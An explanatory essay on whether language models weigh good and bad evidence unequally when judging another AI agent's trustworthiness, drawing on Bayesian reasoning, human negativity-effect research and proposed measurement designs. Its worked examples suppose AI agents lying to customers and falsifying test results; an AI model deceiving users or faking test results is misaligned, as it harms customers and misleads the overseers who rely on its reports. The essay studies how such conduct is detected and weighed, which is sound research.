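# Do language models update asymmetrically on good and bad evidence about an agent's trustworthiness?

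## What asymmetric updating about trustworthiness means

Asymmetric updating means changing a belief by different amounts after good and bad evidence. People do it when they judge character: an immoral act usually changes their opinion of someone more than a moral act does, which psychologists call the negativity effect. A language model may now have to make a similar judgement in a system of several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence, most of them built on language models), where it reads another agent's record and decides whether to admit that agent, rely on it or check its work. Whether models weigh good and bad acts as people do is a separate question from whether they weigh them correctly. Nobody appears to have published a version of the classic human experiment in which a language model judges an AI agent, so any answer has to draw on studies that each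 cover part of the question.

Suppose a model reads the log of an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent had twelve chances to gain by lying to a customer. It lied once and was honest the other eleven times. To decide how far to trust the agent, the model needs the probability that the agent is trustworthy, which is different from the 92% share of honest acts in the log. Estimating that probability requires some idea of how often trustworthy and untrustworthy agents lie.

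### Odds and likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of an act is the probability of the act if the agent is trustworthy, divided by its probability if the agent is not. A ratio above 1 counts in the agent's favour, and a ratio below 1 counts against the agent. Acts with ratios further from 1 are more diagnostic, meaning they better distinguish trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when one writes the belief as odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1):

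odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio of the act

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the log-odds scale zero stands for even odds, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up.

Suppose a trustworthy agent behaves well 98% of the time and an untrustworthy one 80%. The second figure is high because an agent that lied constantly would soon be caught, and most dishonest acts occur among many ordinary ones. A good act then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, which adds 0.20 to the natural log-odds that the agent is trustworthy. A bad act has a ratio of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, which subtracts 2.30, so it takes 12 good acts to make up for one bad act. From even odds, trust should rise to 55% after one good act and fall to 9% after one bad act.

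The refund agent's record contains eleven acts. The honest ones raise the log-odds that it is trustworthy by 2.23 and its one lie lowers them by 2.30, so a judge who started at 50% should end at 48%.

An ideal reasoner therefore already updates asymmetrically, in this example by a factor of about eleven, so bias has to mean a departure from the correct asymmetry. A judge who let each good act cancel one bad act would treat the log as ten good acts and arrive at 88%, which is a large error.

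The mistake is also easy to miss if one only asks judges to predict the agent's next act. A judge who is 48% confident that the agent is trustworthy should still put the probability that its next act will be honest at about 89%, because even untrustworthy agents mostly behave well. The judge at 88% would say 96%. Their predictions differ by only seven percentage points, despite a forty-point difference in their confidence that the agent is trustworthy.

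The size of the right asymmetry depends on how often trustworthy and untrustworthy agents behave well. If untrustworthy agents behaved well only half the time, five good acts would be enough to offset a bad one. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) that strong control systems can hold back the growth of trust, because observers may attribute good conduct to the controls. If both kinds of agent behave well under surveillance, the likelihood ratio of a good act is close to 1, so even a long clean record under surveillance is weak evidence of trustworthiness.

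An unequal response is thus not proof of bias on its own. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models revised their estimates of a patient's risk more after worsening evidence than after matched improving evidence. The gap averaged 4.8 percentage points for subtle evidence and 19.7 for strong evidence. Limited room for revision near 0 or 100% does not fully explain it, because strong worsening evidence still produced the larger revision in 67% of cases when the researchers divided each revision by the room available. But some of the gap could be correct if signs of deterioration are more diagnostic than signs of recovery. The experiment is good evidence that models can respond unequally to good and bad news, but it concerns patients and provides little evidence about how models judge anyone's honesty.

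### Where a judge can go wrong

One formula covers both the ideal judge and the biased ones:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + w+ × (sum of the log ratios of good acts) + w− × (sum of the log ratios of bad acts)

The prior log-odds express prior trust, which is how much a judge trusts an agent before seeing any of its acts. The judge multiplies the log ratios of good acts by the evidence weight w+ and those of bad acts by w−. Both weights are 1 for an ideal Bayesian. A judge with w− below 1 is too lenient about bad acts, and one with w+ above 1 is too impressed by good ones. The formula yields a belief, which the judge must then turn into an answer. Distortion can enter through the prior trust, the evidence weights, or this last step.

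Mayer and colleagues call prior trust the "propensity to trust" and treat it as a stable trait that differs from person to person and governs how much someone trusts a stranger. A high prior is a bias only if it doesn't match the population being judged. If nine in ten agents in a marketplace are trustworthy, a judge should start out 90% confident that any given agent there is trustworthy.

A model can misweigh evidence regardless of whether the evidence is good or bad. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared language models' log-odds updates with the updates implied by the models' own likelihoods. In a typical item, a speaker mentioned a taste for "social observers", and the researchers measured how far this shifted the model's odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. With perfect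 updating, the slope of actual against implied updates would be 1. The tabulated slopes for five model families ran from about 0.30 to 0.48, so all of these models moved too little, though larger models were mostly nearer to 1. The largest had under 15 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that the unusual wording of the evidence explains part of the shortfall, so the exact slopes may not carry over to current systems.

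Sluggish updating can be mistaken for charity. If a judge gives good and bad acts alike a weight of 0.4, one lie lowers its trust from 50% to 28%, while the ideal judge's trust falls to 9%. One honest act raises its trust from 50% to 52%, while the ideal judge's rises to 55%. The judge looks forgiving if we consider only the lie, but it discounts good news by the same factor. People also often read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. In the 98%/80% example, honest acts are weak evidence and lies are strong evidence, so a judge with that habit would have w+ above 1 and w− below 1 without having any particular attitude to honesty.

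People do sometimes give truly unequal weight to good and bad evidence. *Managing Self-Confidence* found that people gave more weight to positive than to negative feedback about their own ability, and also updated too little overall. Both tendencies were much weaker in a control task that did not involve the participants' egos. Giving more weight to positive feedback is the reverse of the negativity effect, so the direction of an asymmetry seems to depend on who is being judged and what the judge would like to be true.

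A judge with wrong beliefs about the rates can also appear to weight evidence wrongly. Suppose a judge reasons perfectly but believes that untrustworthy agents misbehave half the time. If we measured its updates against the 98%/80% rates, it would appear to have a w+ of 3.3 and a w− of 1.4.

We can't tell from a single answer which distortion produced it, because different distortions can lead to the same answer. Suppose a judge reads the refund agent's log and replies "70%", while the ideal judge who starts at even odds would say 48%. The last three judges in this table would all reply "70%".

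| Judge | No acts yet | One lie | Twelve honest acts | Eleven honest acts, one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, starting at even odds | 50% | 9% | 92% | 48% |
| Prior trust of 71%, both weights 1 | 71% | 20% | 97% | 70% |
| Even prior, w− of 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 92% | 70% |
| Even prior, w+ of 1.41 | 50% | 9% | 97% | 70% |

These judges would answer differently on other records. But a judge that held the correct belief throughout and added the same 0.92 of log-odds to every answer would match the judge with high prior trust on every possible record. Distinguishing these two requires evidence other than their answers.

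Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, studies the same problem in people, using a model with separate weights for good news, bad news and the prior. Participants in the laboratory experiment estimated the share of red balls in an urn after seeing a few draws. When the analysis allowed for only two biases, participants as a group seemed to neglect their prior beliefs and overreact to the draws. When it allowed for more, such as a tendency to expect streaks to continue, the evidence of overreaction disappeared and only the neglect of priors remained. An experiment that fits w+ and w− to a language model's answers but leaves out its prior trust risks the same kind of error.

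Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give direct evidence that the step from belief to answer can fail. They had models play games against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or identities, and recovered the models' internal beliefs with linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a network's internal states. In four of five tests, the internal beliefs were more accurate than what the models said when asked. One experiment was fairly close to vetting, because the model had to infer which of two types of opponent it faced from a series of moves. Llama 3.1 70B's internal updates were about the right size at first but became too small as the rounds went on. The two types of opponent differed in strategy, though, not in honesty.

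### Integrity and ability

An agent can let its user down by lacking integrity (the willingness to act honestly) or ability (skill at the task). Mayer and colleagues define integrity a little more broadly, as adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. They stress that ability is specific to a domain, so someone may trust a colleague with an analysis but not with an important customer. They also include benevolence, the wish to do good to the trusting party in particular. They expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, when the trusting party has little to go on but the other party's record and what others say, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. A model that vets an unfamiliar agent is at that early stage.

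The distinction matters because, for ability, good evidence can deserve more weight than bad. Suppose a skilled agent solves a certain hard problem 60% of the time and an unskilled one 5%. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 12 (+2.48 in log-odds) and a failure a ratio of 0.42 (−0.86), so one success should outweigh two failures. A judge that applied the rule for lies to failed tasks would be far too harsh on competent agents that attempt difficult things. Much of an agent's log is also ambiguous. A false statement to a customer may be a lie or a mistake, and the judge has to determine which before it can choose a likelihood ratio.

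### Trust as a stated belief and trust as a costly choice

Asking a model for a percentage gives its stated belief, but one can also observe what it does when trusting is risky. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from the act of taking the risk, which results from trust but also depends on the stakes. On their account, monitoring is a sign that someone has not taken the risk. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies this idea by comparing how much an agent pays to verify its partner's work with how much the same model pays when it plays without any memory of the partner. Less checking than this baseline counts as trust.

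The two kinds of measure need not agree. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the trust game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to give back. The models played the sender as various invented people, and were also asked how traits such as age or openness would affect a person's trust. The researchers then compared the predicted order of trust with the order of the amounts sent. The median rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.49 and 0.80 depending on the model. Explaining the game before asking for the predictions did not generally improve agreement, and two of the models dropped to 0.40. The partner had no record in this part of the study, so the result concerns whether models act on their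 stated beliefs and does not show how they weigh evidence.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap. In about 95% of their repeated games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best move given its own internal belief. A model could therefore give a well-calibrated 48% for the refund agent and still act as if the figure were 90% or 10%. (How low trust must fall before the model should refuse depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.) If a system acts on a model's choices, measuring those choices is more important than measuring the model's stated probabilities, but the choices are harder to interpret because they reflect both its beliefs and its willingness to take risks.

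### Base models and RLHF

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and assorted calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had the later training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

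The later training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example questions with good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some methods drop the reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). RLHF is now one stage among several, and Lambert describes its main effect as stylistic, making answers warm and engaging as well as reliable.

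That warmth is the reason to suspect that RLHF makes models too charitable. People may prefer answers that speak well of others, and a model that learns this preference could apply it when it judges an agent. RLHF might change only the reported answer and not the underlying belief, or it might also change prior trust or the evidence weights. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the same records would show whether the later training makes a difference, but it wouldn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. Sobotka and colleagues made this kind of comparison on the narrower question of whether models' beliefs differ from their reports and actions. They found qualitatively similar gaps in base models, so preference training is unlikely to be the only cause of those gaps.

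## Why people count immoral acts for more than moral ones

The negativity effect may have little to do with character in particular. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) proposed in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* that bad things have a larger psychological effect than equally good ones, and that this may be a general law. They thought the evidence was strongest for impressions of other people. A narrower explanation, the diagnosticity account, is that immoral acts are more informative about a person than moral acts are. If this is right, observers who give immoral acts more weight are roughly following Bayes' rule, and they would give good news more weight wherever it was more informative. The difference matters for language models because a general tendency to react more strongly to bad news, learned from human writing, would be a bias, while learning people's sense of which acts are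 diagnostic would often lead a model to the right judgment.

### Which acts fit which people

Reeder and Brewer (1979) argued that observers assume each trait allows a certain range of behaviour, and that this range is wider for immoral traits than for moral ones. For example, observers assume that an honest person almost always tells the truth, but that a dishonest person also tells the truth much of the time. A lie is therefore strong evidence that someone is dishonest, while a true statement is only weak evidence that someone is honest.

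The restriction is reversed for ability. A strong chess player can lose through tiredness or carelessness, but a weak one can't play a brilliant game by trying harder. So a brilliant game is good evidence that a player is skilled, while a poor game is only weak evidence that they aren't.

Skowronski and Carlston (1987) turned this into a theory of evidence, and in a 1989 review they compared it with other explanations of the negativity effect. They treated each act as a cue for placing someone in a category such as "honest" or "dishonest". A cue's weight depends on how much more closely observers associate it with one category than with the other, much like the likelihood ratio. Whether the act is good or bad does not itself affect the weight. Immoral acts are strong cues because honest people seldom commit them. In judgments of ability, great achievements are strong cues, since unskilled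 people seldom manage them.

An unbiased observer should give immoral acts more weight than moral ones exactly when bad people behave well more often than good people behave badly. Let *a* be the probability that a good person acts badly, and *b* the probability that a bad person acts well. A good act multiplies the odds that someone is good by (1 − *a*)/*b*, and a bad act multiplies the odds that they are bad by (1 − *b*)/*a*. If *a* + *b* < 1, which is the condition for good acts to count in someone's favour, the second factor is larger exactly when *b* > *a*.

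The refund example fits this condition (*a* is 2% and *b* is 80%). If we replace "good" with "skilled", the same formula gives the reversal for ability, as in the earlier example of the hard problem, where *a* is 40% and *b* is only 5%.

### People who change

Most tests of the account use short descriptions of someone whose behaviour changes partway through. *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias" in updating and attributions* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example from this research in which a woman called Laura translates for a foreigner in a restaurant, gives money to charity, and then heckles someone speaking on human rights. Other participants read about people who change from bad to good. If immoral acts weigh more, opinion should fall further when a good person turns bad than it rises when a bad person turns good.

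In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013) found that immoral acts changed impressions more than moral ones, while displays of high ability changed them more than displays of low ability. They explained both results by arguing that people give more weight to behaviour they believe is less frequent. Immoral acts and highly able performances are both uncommon. Brain scans taken during the task were consistent with this explanation. Activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex rose when participants updated their impressions in response to immoral or highly able behaviour, and it varied with how frequent people thought a behaviour was.

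When people judge ability, good performances count for more than bad ones, which is the best evidence against a general rule that bad outweighs good. From moral judgments alone, it is hard to tell whether immoral acts count for more because they are rare or because they are threatening, since they are usually both rarer and more alarming than moral acts. Impressive performances are rare but not alarming, and people still gave them extra weight.

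An unbiased observer should change their opinion more after a rare act than after a common one. Their opinion after an act, averaged over the possible acts according to how likely each one seemed, must equal their opinion beforehand. Otherwise they could predict which way their mind would change, and should have changed it already. So if one of two possible acts is half as likely as the other, it must move their opinion twice as far. In the refund example, an observer who starts at even odds on the agent's trustworthiness considers a lie about one-eighth as likely as an honest act, so a lie moves their estimate about eight times as far (41 percentage points down, against 5 up).

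This argument determines only the ratio between the two changes in impression. Good and bad people are about equally unlikely to write with a fountain pen, so seeing someone do it reveals nothing about their honesty, however rare it is. Frequency is also a poor guide for comparing extreme acts. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Cone and Ferguson (2015) that indirectly measured people's automatic evaluations. Learning that a man had mutilated a small animal damaged a good impression more than learning that he had donated a kidney repaired a bad one, even though kidney donation is also very rare. The change depended on whether participants thought the cruelty revealed the man's true character, which fits Skowronski and Carlston's theory better than a simple count of how often people do such things.

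The size of the effect varies a good deal. For *Focusing on the positive or the negative*, Xie, Chen and Wu (2023) translated and adapted behaviour descriptions from Mende-Siedlecki's collection and ran an online study of 231 people in China. Each participant read about 18 invented people, one deed at a time, and rated their trustworthiness from 1 to 9 after each deed. Six of the invented people did three moral things followed by two immoral ones, and another six did three immoral things followed by two moral ones. Among participants who saw themselves as more independent of others, ratings fell by an average of 4.30 points for the invented people who worsened and rose by 4.03 for those who improved, a difference of only about 7%. Over the whole sample, the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for variation among these twelve invented people, though twelve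 is a small number for estimating that variation.

### Trust that is easier to lose than to gain

Research on public attitudes to risk independently reached a similar result. Slovic (1993) asked people how news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its management, and found that bad news would lower trust more than good news would raise it, which he called the "trust asymmetry". Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, cites three studies from 2002 to 2005 in which trust was easier to destroy than to create, and notes that most of the evidence comes from Western countries.

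Liang therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 1,973 people in mainland China. Some read a news story about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed the frying oil every day to protect customers' health. Others read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by going a long time without changing the oil, and a control group read no story. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that most people can be trusted. The good story raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad one lowered it by 0.43, nearly twice as much.

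This shows that the asymmetry also occurs outside the West, but not whether the participants were biased. The two stories dealt with the same subject, but breaking the law for months may reveal more about a person than following good practice does. Liang measured trust in people generally, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much trust in the seller or the manager changed. A model could copy this response and trust every agent less after one agent's misconduct, which would be a problem with its prior trust rather than with how it weighs evidence.

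### When good and bad acts are equally informative

If diagnosticity fully explained the asymmetry, the asymmetry should disappear once good and bad behaviour are equally informative. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants watched two people, "Decider A" and "Decider B", repeatedly choose between giving a stranger more electric shocks for more money and fewer shocks for less money. The researchers generated these choices with a formula that included harm aversion, a number from 0 (caring only about profit) to 1 (caring only about sparing the victim pain). The bad decider had a harm aversion of 0.3 and would inflict an extra shock for about 43 pence, while the good decider had 0.7 and wanted about £2.40.

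Participants predicted each choice and then saw whether they were right. After every third choice, they rated the decider from "nasty" to "nice", and in most of the studies they also said how certain they were of that rating. The researchers matched the two sequences so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally fast about both deciders.

To analyse the predictions, they fitted a Bayesian model in which a participant's belief about a decider has an average, which is the participant's best guess at the decider's harm aversion, and a variance, which is the uncertainty about that guess. Each new choice moves the guess in proportion to the uncertainty, so a participant who feels sure of a decider's character barely reacts to a surprise. The model also includes volatility, which sets how quickly the belief can drift over time. Higher volatility goes with more uncertainty and therefore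 larger revisions.

In the first study, with 38 participants in a laboratory, beliefs about the bad decider were more volatile than beliefs about the good one. The gap was 0.43 on the model's logarithmic scale, compared with 0.02 for an ideal observer who saw the same choices. By the researchers' conversion, a gap of 0.43 means that the variance of beliefs was lower for the good decider by somewhat less than a fifth. Participants also reported being less sure about the bad decider. The result held in an online study of 163 people and in another of 135 in which the deciders behaved less predictably. The online samples leave out many inattentive or confused people. In the first online study, the researchers excluded 87 of 253 recruits because their predictions were worse than chance.

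An expectation that people are mostly good, which would make the bad decider more surprising, doesn't seem to explain the result. Siegel and colleagues asked a separate group of 30 people to predict how most people would choose. Their average prediction corresponded to a harm aversion of 0.445, slightly nearer the bad decider than the good one. This was not significantly different from the midpoint, although a group of 30 could miss a modest difference. Among the original participants, those who expected better behaviour at the start did not show a larger gap in volatility.

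A fourth study replaced the shocks with basketball scores for half of its 220 participants. Beliefs about unskilled players were no more volatile than beliefs about skilled ones, which suggests that the extra uncertainty comes from suspecting someone's character rather than from low performance in general. But it can spread to beliefs about ability. When 189 people learned about both the morals and the basketball skills of two deciders who were about equally good at basketball, their beliefs about the bad decider's skill were slightly more volatile than their beliefs about the good decider's. *'If Immoral Then Unable'* (2026) reports a related spillover. In its four experiments with 1,418 people, immoral acts lowered opinions of someone's ability more than incompetent acts lowered opinions of their morality.

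### Room for forgiveness

The finding that bad impressions are easier to revise is compatible with the negativity effect. Both patterns appeared in Siegel and colleagues' last study, in which each of 364 participants learned about one decider, good or bad, whose harm aversion then rose or fell by 0.2. On average, ratings moved by 22 points when a decider got worse and by 11 points when a decider improved, which is the negativity effect. Ratings also moved more for deciders who had started out bad (19 points) than for those who had started out good (15 points), but this difference appeared only when deciders improved.

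The negativity effect therefore depends on whether the new evidence is good or bad, while the extra volatility depends on what the observer already thinks of the person. A single betrayal can greatly reduce trust and leave the observer with a low opinion that they are ready to revise. If the betrayal was out of character, later good conduct can correct that opinion fairly quickly.

The researchers' model did not predict that the direction of change would matter. They suggest that when a good person starts behaving badly, the observer senses a threat, becomes less certain, and so learns faster. In support of this, participants whose uncertainty changed more also revised their ratings more. Part of the pattern may instead come from the rating scale, because a good decider who improves has less room to rise on it than a bad one. The scale can't explain the volatility results in the earlier studies,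 which came from participants' predictions, not their ratings.

Siegel and colleagues' participants seem to have given more weight to evidence about someone they already suspected. The formula with fixed evidence weights w+ and w− would therefore describe them poorly, because under it a given act changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the judge already believes.

A willingness to revise a bad opinion also has no effect without new evidence. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, pointed out that people tend to avoid those they think badly of. They have more contact with those they think well of, which corrects mistaken good impressions, but they may never see the evidence against a mistaken bad one. Bad impressions can therefore last longer even if every observer weighs the evidence perfectly. They are more likely to change when circumstances keep bringing people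 together. Participants in Siegel and colleagues' experiments had to keep watching the bad decider, whom they might have chosen to avoid outside the laboratory.

### Where the effect weakens or reverses

The negativity effect is strongest for extreme behaviour. Much of the older research asked about theft or violence, which good people rarely commit, while everyday judgements are mostly about small slights and favours. The wrong in Siegel and colleagues' task was fairly mild, since the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and they caution that their results may not apply to assault or murder.

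Reeder and Brewer's assumption about out-of-character acts may not hold for moderate behaviour. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017) reports four studies in which Italian and American participants judged how likely moderately moral and immoral people were to act out of character. Contrary to that assumption, participants thought a moral person was more likely to act immorally than an immoral person was to act morally. Suppose observers believe that fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 20% of the time. A fair act should then raise a 50% estimate that someone is fair to 78%, while an unfair act should lower it to 27%, a slightly smaller change. The finding limits the negativity effect but does not count against the diagnosticity account, which predicts a mild positivity effect for observers with these beliefs.

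One honest act is weak evidence that someone is honest, but a long run of them is stronger evidence, because dishonest people are unlikely to be honest every time. An observer can therefore count one lie heavily and still trust someone with a long clean record without contradiction.

New information can also change what an earlier act meant. Kim and colleagues gave 122 American adults 24 short stories that revealed a person's motive late. In one, a fishing boat captain decides against buying nets that would kill fewer dolphins. Some participants first learned that the nets would cost members of his crew their jobs, and later that the captain sold dolphin fins on the black market. Others learned the same facts in the opposite order. Participants changed their opinions more when the good motive came second, which is the reverse of the usual asymmetry. This reversal disappeared when the late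 information was unrelated to the earlier act.

Participants tended to take a good motive as a sign that circumstances had forced the person to act as they did, which partly explains the result. But both orders ended with the same facts, so a judge unaffected by order would give the same final rating either way. That judge's rating would still rise more in one order than it fell in the other whenever the full story was closer to the moral version than to the immoral one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an excuse can undo a bad impression than that people weigh good news more heavily. It is relevant to vetting because an agent that explains its misconduct is offering this kind of new motive, and the explanation may be false.

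Liking someone distorts judgement in a different way. In *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* (Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues, 2022), 653 Polish participants made facial expressions at a woman on what appeared to be a video call. She was a recorded actress who either copied their expressions, which made them like her, or kept a still face. Participants then read one of three reports from her supervisor. In one, she had altered a job sheet to hide being late. In another, she always admitted to being late, and the third had no information about her morality. Participants then rated her moral character from 1 to 7.

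| Supervisor's report | She copied expressions | She kept a still face |
|---|---|---|
| Honest about lateness | 5.77 | 5.18 |
| No moral information | 5.04 | 3.98 |
| Altered the job sheet | 3.59 | 2.53 |

The dishonest report lowered the woman's average rating by 1.45 points whether or not participants liked her. Liking raised her initial rating but did not reduce the drop, so in these ratings it resembled higher prior trust rather than a lower w−. The honest report raised her rating by 0.73 points if participants liked her and by 1.20 if they did not, perhaps because a rating that is already high has less room to rise. In a later study with 398 people, Bocian and colleagues found that participants revised their opinions three times as much when they learned of immoral conduct after forming a like or dislike as when they learned of the conduct first. A pleasant manner can therefore mislead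 people, but they rely on it less once they have real evidence.

The last limit concerns who is judging. Xie and colleagues also ran a laboratory version of the shock task with 59 students, who played the victim and watched others decide whether to give up money to shorten the shocks. After 32 choices, a kind decider became less kind and an unkind one became kinder, until both were equally, and moderately, averse to causing harm. Students who defined themselves more through their relationships (an "interdependent self-construal") raised their rating of the improving decider by 1.57 points on a nine-point scale and lowered their rating of the worsening one by only 0.71. More independent students showed no clear difference.

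Ratings averaged over all the students also changed more for the decider who improved. The deciders' starting points explain much of this apparent reversal of the negativity effect. A third decider, whose harm aversion was middling throughout, received an average rating of about 6.0. Just before the change, the kind decider was rated 7.5 and the unkind one 3.6, so to reach that rating the unkind one had to rise 2.4 points and the kind one had to fall 1.5. On these figures, the average student's rating moved a little under 60% of the distance in each case, so the updating was not asymmetric.

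The difference between students is harder to dismiss. More interdependent participants updated less negatively in the laboratory (a correlation of −0.40) and in the online study (−0.16), where the negativity effect disappeared among them but did not reverse. Liang found something similar in an exploratory analysis, in which more collectivist respondents reacted more to the good news story. But a writing exercise meant to put people in a collectivist or an individualist frame of mind made no significant difference. The desire to keep relationships going probably does make people judge more leniently, but the evidence is mostly correlational. A language model trained to please people might become more lenient in the same way.

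### What a human-like model would do

The simplest prediction is that a model should lower its trust in someone who turns from honest to dishonest acts more than it raises its trust in someone who does the opposite. Passing this test would prove little, because a model that gave low scores to any text with negative words would also pass. Comparing integrity with ability is much more informative. A human-like model should lower its opinion of a programmer's integrity more for a falsified test result than it would raise it for an honest report. But it should raise its opinion of the programmer's skill more for solving a very hard problem than it would lower it for a failed attempt. A model that always gave bad news more weight would get the skill judgment wrong, and a model that was charitable about everything would get the integrity judgment wrong.

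The asymmetry should also depend on how common the model estimates an act to be. It should be large for acts that, by the model's estimate, honest people almost never commit, and small or even reversed for minor lapses that it predicts from nearly everyone. A model whose asymmetry stayed the same regardless of these estimates would be imitating the typical human verdict without the reasoning that makes it sensible.

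Siegel and colleagues' work also implies that when good and bad acts are equally informative, a human-like model should be less certain about a bad agent than about a good one, and quicker to revise its opinion if the agent's behaviour improves. It should show no such difference between unskilled and skilled agents. An ideal Bayesian would show no difference in either case, so a model can't be both human-like and correct on this test. A model that resembled Bocian and colleagues' participants would also be wrong, because it would trust a friendly agent more than a curt one with an identical record.

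## How to measure the asymmetry in a language model

The simplest experiment would show a model one good act and one bad act and record which changes its trust more. If trust fell more than it rose, the model might be biased, but it might also have had more room to lower its trust than to raise it, or the bad act might have been stronger evidence. A fair test has to rule out both of these other explanations before it can show that the model weighs good and bad evidence differently.

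### Why trust can fall further without bias

A model that rates an unknown agent as 80% likely to be trustworthy can raise that rating by at most 20 points but can lower it by up to 80. Suppose a good act is three times as likely from a trustworthy agent as from an untrustworthy one, and the reverse is true of a bad act. The two acts are equally strong evidence, but an ideal Bayesian who starts at 80% should rise to 92% after the good act and drop to 57% after the bad one, a fall nearly twice as large as the rise.

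One correction is to divide each change in an estimate by the most it could have moved in that direction. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* applies this to estimates of a patient's risk. After the correction, updates on subtle evidence were slightly larger towards improvement (by 0.03 of the possible change), while updates on moderate and strong evidence were still larger towards worsening, by 0.06 and 0.16.

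This correction can overshoot, because dividing by the available room exaggerates rises when the starting estimate is high and falls when it is low. The ideal judge in the example uses 62% of the room above 80% and only 29% of the room below, which looks like a bias towards good news, but the two changes are equal in log-odds (1.10). The clinical result for strong evidence probably still holds, because the excess response to worsening was greatest (0.32) when the earlier risk estimate was lowest, where the correction exaggerates falls in estimated risk rather than rises.

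Measuring updates in log-odds corrects for the scale but not for differences between the acts. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that classifiers trying to infer moral alignment from behaviour were right 43.0% of the time for "Evil" alignments and 30.5% for "Good" ones. It explains the gap much as the diagnosticity account would, saying that evil characters commit distinctive violations while good ones act much like neutral characters or rule-followers. Good and bad acts therefore have to be matched by likelihood ratio, because matching them by how severe or admirable they seem would not remove this difference.

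### Asking how telling each act is

The test therefore starts with how likely each type of agent is to be honest. In the simplest version, the prompt states these rates, for example that trustworthy agents of this kind are honest 98% of the time and untrustworthy ones 80%. This checks whether a model weighs evidence properly when it is given the rates, but a system that vets agents rarely has them.

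A second form of the experiment uses realistic acts, such as falsifying a test result, and asks the model how often trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would do such a thing given the chance. The experimenter then compares the model's updates with the updates those estimates imply, so that an odd belief about how agents behave is not mistaken for an error in weighing evidence.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran into two problems with this kind of question. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one had performed surgery. In 99–100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no evidence weight can be calculated. The order of the questions also changed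 Claude's answers. When it estimated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%, but when it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%.

The experimenter can partly fix both problems by asking for the likelihoods in a separate conversation and by asking for a count out of 10,000 so that rare acts don't round to zero. If the model still answers "none", the act is unsuitable for the fit.

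One can also read the likelihoods from the probabilities a model gives to words, as Imran and colleagues did, using separate runs for the prior, the likelihood and the updated belief. For vetting, one would compare the probability the model gives the words "falsified the test result" after a description of a trustworthy agent with the probability it gives them after a description of an untrustworthy one. This also works for base models.

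### Measuring trust before and after

Next, the model estimates the probability that the agent is trustworthy, first with no record and then with one. The prompt should define the two types of agent, because "trustworthy" could otherwise mean something different after each record.

The model should not see its earlier estimate, because it may stay consistent with that estimate and so appear to underweight all evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, 2025) asked models about the latitude of cities and then gave them advice supposedly from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when a placeholder hid it. In the clinical study, telling the model that its earlier risk estimate was 90% instead of 10% raised its new estimate by 26 points, though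 the patient's current data were the same.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured models' beliefs by the probabilities they assigned to multiple-choice options instead of asking for written percentages, and rotated the options so that a preference for "A" or "B" would cancel out. Smaller models' beliefs differed visibly depending on whether the evidence came in one prompt or over a running conversation. Models also favoured a person describing a social conflict more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same evidence. A judge that converses with the agent it is vetting could become more lenient in the same way, so the basic test should present the agent's record as a document and treat conversation as a separate condition.

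Probabilities read from a model in this way may need rescaling. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's raw scores by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. Without that step, its prior log-odds and both evidence weights would have been 3.3 times too large, but the ratio of w− to w+ would have been the same. The ratio is therefore safer to compare across models.

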